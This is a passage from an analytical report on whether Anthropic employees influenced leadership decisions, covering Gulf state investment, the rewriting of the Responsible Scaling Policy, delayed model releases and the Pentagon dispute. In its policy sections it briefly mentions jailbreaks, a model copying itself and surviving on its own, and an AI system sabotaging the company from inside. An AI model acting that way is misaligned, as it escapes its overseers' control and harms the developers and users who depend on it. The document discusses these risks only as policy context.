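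That reply is coherent, since someone can support a higher tax on everybody without volunteering to pay it alone. But it fits poorly with Anthropic's theory of a race to the top. Anthropic had refused Saudi money, its rivals had gone on making deals in the Gulf, and Anthropic was now moving towards their position. An employee who had joined because of that theory had good reason to ask which of its other standards the company would keep once competitors ignored them.

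### The reaction inside and outside the company

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees asked that question. They could have asked it under the message, in their own Slack channels or at Amodei's next fortnightly talk. The Intercept and The Decoder quote the message but no employee replies. Little about the internal reaction seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether most employees were angry, resigned or convinced.

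The leak is weak evidence of widespread opposition among staff. It shows that one person with access to the message was willing to give it to a journalist. That person may have been furious about the plan or may simply have thought it newsworthy, and even if they were furious, few colleagues may have felt the same way.

Resignations do not show a revolt either. Zeki Data's hiring figures for 2025 make a mass walkout over the Gulf unlikely, though a handful of departures could easily go unnoticed in them. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026, the same month Anthropic announced that MGX had invested, but in his letter he wrote about values in general and named no decision. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh reportedly left over the dangers of AI and the race between companies.

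The criticism on record comes from outsiders. The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard because in May 2026 the company published a policy paper about keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments and also took more money from MGX. It quoted Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who said that Abu Dhabi resembled China in its extensive use of AI surveillance. He said Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism looked more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction. Anthropic declined to comment.

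Some employees may well have agreed with Tokson. Others may have been more irritated by the press coverage than by the plan, especially if they thought Amodei had been unusually honest about its drawbacks. Outside criticism cannot show which reaction was more common among staff.

### Who invested, and with what rights

State funds from both countries Amodei had mentioned soon became Anthropic shareholders. The company's announcements list the main investors in each funding round.

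| Announced | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf funds among the main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (as a co-lead) and Qatar Investment Authority |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX |

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's state fund, with about $557 billion in assets. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reports that QIA confirmed its 2025 investment but not the amount. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA liked Anthropic's lead in selling AI to businesses and in writing code (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). These are ordinary commercial reasons, and they fit Amodei's description of a passive investor.

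The September announcement came about six weeks after the Slack message. Large funding rounds take time to negotiate, so Anthropic may already have been talking to QIA when Amodei wrote to his staff. If so, leadership had largely made the decision before telling employees, who had very little time to change it.

MGX has closer ties to the state's security apparatus. G42 and Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Anthropic (2026) named MGX as one of five co-leads of the February round, behind the two lead investors, but did not disclose how much it paid. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". The talks were not final, and Bloomberg said the money would add to MGX's existing commitment,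 so the fund may have owned shares before February.

If MGX paid $900 million, near the top of what "hundreds of millions" could mean, it supplied 3% of the $30 billion. How much QIA contributed, and how much MGX contributed in May, is unknown, and those amounts may have been larger. Even so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have depended on Gulf money. Mowshowitz, citing the prospectus, reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

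Amodei could not have known in July 2025 how eager other investors would be. He could also reply that $132 billion is not much for a company whose computing commitments Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. But the prediction most important to his argument, that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf money, looks weaker now. If staff accepted the plan because of that prediction, they accepted a definite drawback in return for a benefit that may have been small.

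Less is known about the funds' rights. Neither the September 2025 nor the February 2026 announcement mentions any special terms for QIA or MGX. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that, under the prospectus, each share sold to the public carries one vote, while a separate class, largely for strategic partners, has no ordinary votes. Mowshowitz writes that Google and Amazon hold shares of this second class. Neither account says which class the Gulf funds own. Whichever it is, they cannot outvote the founders, who keep just over half the ordinary votes as long as at least three of them remain involved.

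The founders' majority protects well against a hostile vote but does little to prevent informal influence. MGX invested in two rounds in four months, and a company has reason to stay on good terms with a repeat investor. But Anthropic has so much cash that any one fund's goodwill should matter less to it. The Intercept, though critical, thought that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited.

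The Intercept also examined internet records and found that MGX and G42 had set up their systems so that their staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show how, or how much, the companies use Claude, and a company can become a customer without owning shares. But Amodei's distinction between money and data centres leaves out a third way for a government to benefit, which is by using the models.

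### Whether staff changed the plan

The four questions for judging staff influence have fairly simple answers here, mainly because so much of the evidence is missing. The best record of what leadership intended is Amodei's message, in which he said that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. No earlier draft is public. He evidently expected objections, but nobody has shown who objected or how many people agreed with them. Anthropic then did what he had said it would, taking money from Qatar within two months and from Abu Dhabi within seven, and it later went back to Abu Dhabi for more.

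Staff therefore did not stop the plan, and there is no sign that they delayed it. They may have narrowed it before Amodei announced it. He promised to keep the investment passive and to stay out of Gulf data centres, and he may have added those limits because he knew his engineers would not accept a broader deal.

His tone gives this idea some support. He told employees that he was enriching dictators and wished he did not have to, which a chief executive who didn't care what they thought is unlikely to have done. The apology was probably written for staff rather than as public relations, since he would not have called the commentators very stupid in something meant for publication. He also went through employees' likely objections before they could raise them.

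But all of this could be true even if the plan had never changed. Amodei values his reputation for frankness with employees, so he might have taken care over how he announced a decision he had already made. Showing that staff constrained him would require some sign of an earlier, larger plan. An early proposal for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, dropped with a note that researchers would never accept it, would be strong evidence. So would testimony from a Gulf fund that Anthropic had turned down a bigger investment for the same reason.

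Without such a trace, leadership's own preferences easily explain the limits. Since at least 2024, Amodei had argued publicly against letting authoritarian governments get ahead in AI, and keeping the hardware out of their hands follows directly from that. Founders also tend to dislike sharing control. Anthropic's founders later gave themselves a majority of ordinary votes over all their investors, including American ones that raised no concern about dictatorship. They would probably have refused to give a Gulf fund a say in the company even if the staff had been indifferent.

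Shared belief therefore explains the limits better than expected objections do, though those objections probably explain much of the apology. On the available evidence, staff influenced Amodei's justification for the decision more than the decision itself.

Safety-minded staff may have had more effect earlier. In 2024, while rivals were making deals in the Gulf, Anthropic turned down Saudi investment. Its leaders may have avoided the wider region partly because they dreaded explaining such a deal to the many employees who worried about AI and tyranny, but the only reason executives reportedly gave at the time was national security. If fear of their employees' reaction did play a part, it no longer held them back once rivals had taken Gulf money and Washington had dropped its objections.

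## The rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a log of changes, so the policy's history is much better documented than the staff's reaction to Gulf money, about which almost nothing is on record. In 2023 leadership promised to stop building more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. It is harder to tell who inside the company wanted this. The main public defender of the change was Holden Karnofsky, an employee whose job is to reduce risk, so staff may have helped to loosen the policy.

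### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published the first version on 19 September 2023. No company had done this before, and 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic described abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. It later called these capability thresholds.
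2. For each level of danger, it set out the safeguards a model would need. Some would stop users from misusing the model, and others would stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called these levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.
3. It tested its models every three months to see how close they were to the next level.
4. If a model was going to reach that level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

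A model can improve a lot between tests, so the early policy also called for a sixfold safety margin. The tests were meant to identify a model while it was still well short of the dangerous level, so that Anthropic could scale it up fourfold before the next test without reaching that level.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic later dropped the word "implicitly". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both begin by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

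The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the next version, in October 2024, broadened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to act. Since there were always likely to be less careful competitors, the promise was weaker than most readers thought.

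Even so, the policy gave worried employees something to use in an argument. An engineer who thought the safeguards weren't ready didn't have to persuade anyone that Anthropic should slow down, because the company had already agreed in writing to do so. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's effort to stop people from using jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, to get help with chemical and biological weapons. That took work from teams with different bosses and other priorities, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate customers. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the protection it did without something very like the policy.

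He also says that when someone proposed weakening the filters, colleagues often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next published report. These are small decisions, and Karnofsky has an interest in showing that the policy did some good. But he gives a plausible account of how staff can constrain a company through a rule that its leaders have signed and would be embarrassed to break.

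### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a changelog going back to the policy's first version. The table sorts the main changes by their effect.

| Version | Weaker | Stronger | Reworded or hard to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers tougher safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safeguards defined by results instead of a list of controls |
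| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer threats from insiders | None | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; tougher future safeguards become recommendations | Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap | Separate thresholds for novel and known chemical and biological weapons |
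| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic's freedom to pause spelled out |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Revised threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees have to receive the full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in public reports | AI research threshold revised again |

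When it released version 2.0, Anthropic acknowledged in its public log of updates that it had failed to follow the first version to the letter in several ways (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous.

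Anthropic then changed some of the rules it had broken. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a looser duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results. It said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Anthropic does not say who raised this complaint. If it came from the people who ran the tests, staff had helped to relax the policy more than a year before Karnofsky's rewrite, and for a sensible reason.

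### The footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, amended a single footnote about the ASL-3 safeguards, which included security against people who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic had already exempted this security from having to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very capable employees under the control of a foreign government. The amendment extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

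Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 dealt mainly with the danger of large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to gain access through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Its other concern at this level was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, a risk that did not generally depend on theft.

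This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last revised the standard. Anthropic instead made it in the month it had to meet the standard, which gives the impression that it could not meet the old one. Karnofsky's account partly supports that impression. He says there was confusion about what ASL-3 security required. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and another was ambitious but, in his opinion, not reasonably achievable.

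Anthropic called the amendment minor. Nothing public shows who proposed it, or whether staff asked for the change, fought it or hardly noticed.

### What version 3.0 took away

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It no longer includes the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it will do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low.

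The industry list is more demanding. It includes protection meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND. Anthropic presented some of these measures as its own obligations in the old policy. It now promises to argue for them but says it cannot follow them alone.

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon. The old policy was generally understood to require the company to secure the model against state-backed thieves, pause until it could, or invoke the exception for competitors. Under the new policy, it must extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse and warn policymakers about the most likely routes to such a weapon. It can then continue if it publicly explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

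Anthropic still promises to delay development of a "highly capable" model in two situations. As of version 3.4, that means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that had helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse.

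Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic's staff most often describe this situation when they explain why the company has to be at the frontier, and it is also when leadership will be most tempted to cut corners. In such a race, an employee who wants to stop a release has no written promise to point to, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic did delay its latest frontier model by six weeks in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

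### What it added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all the company's public models and the riskiest models it uses only internally, and state how dangerous Anthropic thinks they are with its safeguards in place. Staff experts write the draft and other employees comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the models.

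The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal comments afterwards. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. This gives staff a better chance of being heard, since a written objection will reach people who can overrule the chief executive, though usually after he has decided.

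The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals for improving Anthropic's safeguards. The company describes them as "ambitious but achievable" and grades its own progress. One goal was to build a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. In February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal, so the target doesn't seem to have been easy.

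These are real additions, but they serve a different purpose from the old promise. Anthropic can publicly disclose in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and still release it.

### Why leadership said it changed the policy

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the rewrite to Time magazine by saying that with AI advancing so quickly, it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

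The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that version 3.0 appeared on the day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's limits on military use. But Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, so the Pentagon can't have been the original reason for it.

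Karnofsky explained his reasons in a long post on the day of the release, stressing that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf. In 2023 he had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

His most important argument concerned safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect them against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company almost as much. RAND researchers had written that the highest security level on their scale was not currently possible.

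He thought that pausing alone would help competitors and make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" to a government that saw no emergency. He pointed to the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had activated because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of research, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A warning based on such evidence would probably not convince anyone who was not already worried.

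The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding out that its models were dangerous. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping work for years, everyone involved in the assessment would feel pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky expected people to be more honest in a Risk Report, because a bad result would no longer force the company to stop work.

This is his best argument. But if Anthropic's assessments were open to that kind of pressure, its staff had spent two years vouching for a safety policy that made the company's test results less trustworthy. Removing the penalty should make the assessments more accurate, but an accurate report of a serious danger does little good if the company proceeds anyway.

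Karnofsky wants companies to take commercial costs into account, and says he is looking for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". That aim makes sense to someone who thinks Anthropic's survival at the frontier makes the world safer, but it would appal someone who thinks some risks are too great for any company to take. He acknowledges that many people judge such policies by how strict they are.

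### What outsiders thought

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably after a closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they considered it better for the company to say so than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they valued the information in the new reports, particularly about models unavailable to the public.

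They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Publishing a grim Risk Report would not bring the bad publicity, and perhaps government action, that breaking the old promise would have brought. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic would also largely be assessing itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. They suggested some promises that Anthropic could still have made easily, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

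Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but said people had relied on them. He thought breaking them made it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic in future, including rival laboratories and governments that might want to negotiate a slowdown with it.

Some readers of Karnofsky's post attacked its reasoning. One objected that a company is cautious only as long as it behaves cautiously. If Anthropic drops its restrictions to keep up with a reckless competitor, it becomes less cautious, and the case for keeping it at the frontier weakens. Karnofsky could reply that the two companies would still differ in other ways, such as how much they spend on safety research. But the objection shows why a worried employee should want to know which differences leadership intends to keep.

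Another reader disputed the claim that governments were nowhere near requiring companies to pause. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and every major developer had said it would comply. The reader asked how much stronger a law would have to be before Anthropic kept its commitments. The code leaves much of that judgment to the companies, though, so it might not have forced a careless rival to stop.

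Several critics also thought that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon protections it considered necessary, the company should say so much more loudly. Williams and Freund argued, more mildly, that Anthropic should do more to promote regulation. Leadership moved in that direction in November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws to limit the speed of AI development. He still described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had not returned to the 2023 promise.

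### The versions that followed

Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, saying that "readers" had pointed out two passages that needed clarifying. One new sentence stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. This is the clearest case of Anthropic changing the policy's wording in response to comments, but Anthropic does not say whether the readers were employees. It also says the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, and nobody had doubted that the company was allowed to pause.

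The other clarification concerned the threshold for AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic has now revised twice. The remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross this threshold. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so doubling the pace would mean achieving roughly that in one year.

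In July, Anthropic addressed the case where AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have fallen to threefold without AI, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because threefold progress takes two years to reach ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). But the overall pace has not changed, and Anthropic says this would not count.

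Anthropic defines the threshold this way because it wants to detect the point at which progress starts to run away, not every large contribution that AI makes. That is defensible, but it also means that Claude could be doing a large share of the research at Anthropic without triggering the promises to delay. The changelog attributes the revision to "issues that have come up in discussion", which could mean discussion among staff, with outsiders or both.

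The July version also reduced the number of employees entitled to read the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now only has to share them with at least 200 employees, which was less than 4% of its workforce by November. Everyone with regular clearance still gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a company growing so fast. That explanation is credible after a year of leaks and hacking incidents in the industry.

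But the policy relies on employees to notice when the public report leaves out something important. Two hundred well-chosen experts may be enough, particularly as staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The policy does not specify how leadership must choose the experts, who would be a much weaker check if most of them already agreed with leadership.

### What employees had told people

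The angriest complaint in the discussion under Karnofsky's post was about Anthropic's staff. One commenter said he had asked employees about what he saw as a broken promise not to push the frontier of AI. Many denied that Anthropic had ever made that promise, and told him to hold the company to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because it was an explicit commitment. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens.

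He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found clear and consistent. Karnofsky could not recall seeing such assurances, and was surprised that people complaining of broken promises gave so few details of who had promised what. He had mostly seen one quotation from Evan Hubinger, who thought critics were misrepresenting it. Hubinger had been answering the charge that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He maintained that the text had been very clear about this, not that Anthropic would never change it.

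The commenter relies on his memory of private conversations and names nobody, but his claim is still believable. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment, Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding, and Karnofsky regrets how strongly the original policy gave that impression. Employees who read the same documents would naturally have believed them.

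If so, the old policy may have made staff less inclined to resist. An engineer who believed that leadership had bound itself had less reason to ask for other protections, or to decide in advance what would make her quit. She may have taken the job because of that promise. By the time leadership withdrew it, she had already spent years building the models the policy was supposed to control.

The policy seems to have influenced many ordinary decisions, although leadership seems never to have been willing to let it stop the company altogether. Mikhail Samin's unnamed sources said that the policy's wording was irrelevant to leadership's decisions. But Karnofsky spent a year on the rewrite and complained of the old version's "daily costs", which it probably would not have had if everyone had ignored it.

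### Whether staff were overruled, persuaded or in charge

If leadership overruled its staff, there should be evidence that employees asked it to keep the promise, but there is little. Karnofsky mentions "a fair amount of discussion", particularly inside Anthropic, about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. He also showed people drafts and received many worried questions about how Anthropic was presenting the change. He does not say how many employees wanted to keep the promise, or identify any sentence he changed because of them. Mrinank Sharma's resignation doesn't add to this evidence, because he left two weeks before the new version came out and did not mention it.

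No current employee seems to have attacked the rewrite in public, and those who commented mostly defended it. Hubinger said that the original plan had depended on governments turning such policies into law, which was now extremely unlikely, so Anthropic was right to concentrate on transparency. The other employees' silence is weak evidence that they agreed, since any who objected might well have done so only on Slack.

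It seems more likely that leadership persuaded the safety-minded staff. The argument for version 3.0 starts from a premise most of them already accepted, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anyone who believes that will find it hard to defend a promise that could stop the company from competing for years. In his post, Karnofsky answers a question from an imagined reader who "reluctantly" accepts the change on its merits but is sad about it. That was probably a common reaction among staff too, though he does not say whether he had heard it from colleagues or outsiders.

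There is better evidence that an employee led the change. Karnofsky says when he began, explains what he wanted and complains that it took too long. His account fits Dahl's example of a head of sales who quietly suggests policies that the company president then announces. Kaplan and Amodei may have been publicly explaining a decision that Karnofsky had urged on them for months.

But he is a poor example of the power ordinary staff have. He helped to invent this type of policy, and he is married to the company's president. He also reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together with the chief executive has the formal right to propose changes for the board to approve. His success shows that leadership will listen when a safety expert it trusts says a burdensome promise is a mistake, but not that it would have listened if he had asked for a stricter one.

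Leadership would probably have dropped the promise even without Karnofsky. It saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and it would then have had to pause, invoke the exception for competitors or rewrite the policy. Kaplan's comments suggest that it had little desire to pause. Karnofsky probably had more influence on when the promise was dropped and what replaced it, including the Roadmap. He helped set the Roadmap's goals by asking the people who would do the work whether the goals were achievable.

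The year the rewrite took is harder to explain. Writing the first Risk Reports and agreeing on the Roadmap's goals must have taken months. But colleagues who wanted to keep the promise may also have slowed the work, and the remaining commitments to delay development could have been a concession to them. If so, staff did constrain leadership, though only enough to save part of the promise. Drafts written between February 2025 and February 2026 would show whether those commitments were there from the beginning or were added after someone objected.

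## Model releases and the Pentagon dispute

Leadership can keep to the Responsible Scaling Policy and still choose how fast to release models and who may use them. It has twice held back its best model, in 2022 and in 2026, though in between it came to release products faster than much larger companies. In early 2026 it also refused terms the Pentagon wanted for military use of Claude. Anthropic's defenders often cite the two delays and the refusal because all three were expensive. It is much harder to find out whether anyone outside leadership had to push it to make these decisions.

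### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen. Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for Time magazine. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November. NDTV quotes Amodei as saying on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic feared an early release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

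Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and NDTV reports that it lost the company its lead in the market. Both claims assume that Anthropic would have become as famous as ChatGPT made OpenAI, which is uncertain because OpenAI could move very fast. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, Sam Altman heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and immediately told employees to speed up a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. OpenAI might have responded just as quickly to a public launch, leaving Anthropic with only a short head start. The rumour also defeated much of the purpose of waiting, since OpenAI began to race as soon as it heard about Claude.

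Perrigo interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, and he presents the decision as Amodei's own, without mentioning pressure from staff. A later account, Open Magazine's *The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (2026), describes employees discussing on Slack whether to release Claude. Some wanted to wait, fearing that a successful launch would push other laboratories to hurry. According to the magazine, Amodei shared enough of their fear to hold the model back. It gives no source for the Slack discussion.

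If the discussion took place, some employees asked for a delay and got one. They changed Amodei's decision only if he had been inclined to release the model before hearing from them, and neither account includes a planned launch date or an earlier draft of his reasoning that would show this. The employees may also have disagreed mainly with each other. In a company of 50 people with seven founders, leaders probably took part in the discussion, so asking whether the idea of a delay came from staff or leadership may make little sense.

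The founders do not seem to have regretted the decision. Open Magazine reports that before Anthropic listed its shares, they told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again. This was four years later, when the company was worth more than a trillion dollars and could more easily afford to act on such principles. Still, it is what one would expect them to say if they had wanted to wait in the first place.

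### Releasing more, and faster

After ChatGPT appeared, keeping Claude private could do little to prevent a race. Anthropic let a few companies, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, test the model for some months, then formally introduced it in March 2023. Vox reports that only users Anthropic approved could use the first Claude, while Claude 2 was open to the general public from 11 July 2023. Less than a year later, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

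Anthropic had a reputation for caution but was now selling one of the most advanced models in the world. Perrigo spent three days at its headquarters and found that neither Amodei nor the nine senior employees he interviewed saw a contradiction. Amodei told him that the dangers of AI were "an empirical question", which Anthropic had to answer by building and studying powerful systems. The interviews suggest that by 2024 many senior staff had accepted the case for releasing frontier models, although employees who talk to a reporter at the company's offices are unlikely to be its strongest critics.

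By January 2026 Anthropic was claiming more than 30 new products and features in a single month. It released a new frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in early February. OpenAI had about twice as many employees but was struggling to launch products with as much impact, according to Bloomberg Opinion. One new Anthropic product, for legal work, apparently set off a $300 billion fall in software and financial shares. Later in February, Amodei admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with profits, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

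The January product count is weak evidence of whether staff resist the releases they consider dangerous. It is Anthropic's own count, and it includes minor features as well as important products. An engineer who fears that AI will kill everyone has no particular reason to object to a tool that reviews contracts, but she does have reason to object to a more capable model, or to a release before the safeguards are ready.

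The pace of releases still suggests that worried employees did not regularly delay them. No one seems to have identified a product that Anthropic dropped or postponed in this period because staff objected.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model, which was very good at exploiting weaknesses in software, in February 2026. In April the company released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It did not make models of this class generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

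Suppose Anthropic's rivals were six months behind it in February. If it had released the model immediately, it could have spent six months selling something no rival had. By waiting until June, it gave up four months of those sales, apart from whatever its partners paid. The real lead may have been longer or shorter, but a company competing for customers would not lightly give up any of it.

Anthropic could still use the model itself during those months. Delaying a model's sale reduces revenue but need not slow the company's own research, so an employee whose main fear is that AI will soon build more powerful AI would have gained little from the delay. It did help people who defend computer networks, because early access gave them time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use the same tool to look for them. That advantage was temporary. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese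 model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

The public does not know who proposed holding Mythos back. Employees presumably ran the tests that showed leadership what it could do, but that does not mean they pressed leadership to wait. It would be evidence of pressure if Amodei had planned an earlier launch, perhaps in March, and dropped the plan after the people responsible for cyber safeguards refused to support it.

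Amodei also favoured the delay, judging by how proudly he described it eight months after Anthropic first had the model. He may have argued against it at the time, since executives often come to be proud of things they once resisted. But there is no sign that he did, so the simplest explanation is that he and his staff shared the same worry.

The interruption in June had a different cause. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's statement that it halted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The 19-day interruption should not count as restraint by either leadership or staff, although some of Anthropic's engineers may have welcomed it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill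 Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the government's handling of Fable 5 "terrible" and "ad hoc", although he thinks officials should have the power to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it later.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon dispute gave staff a better opportunity to constrain leadership, because leadership had to accept or refuse a demand by a deadline. Anthropic was willing to supply Claude to the US military, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use. Mowshowitz describes this as a demand for "unfettered access" in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*.

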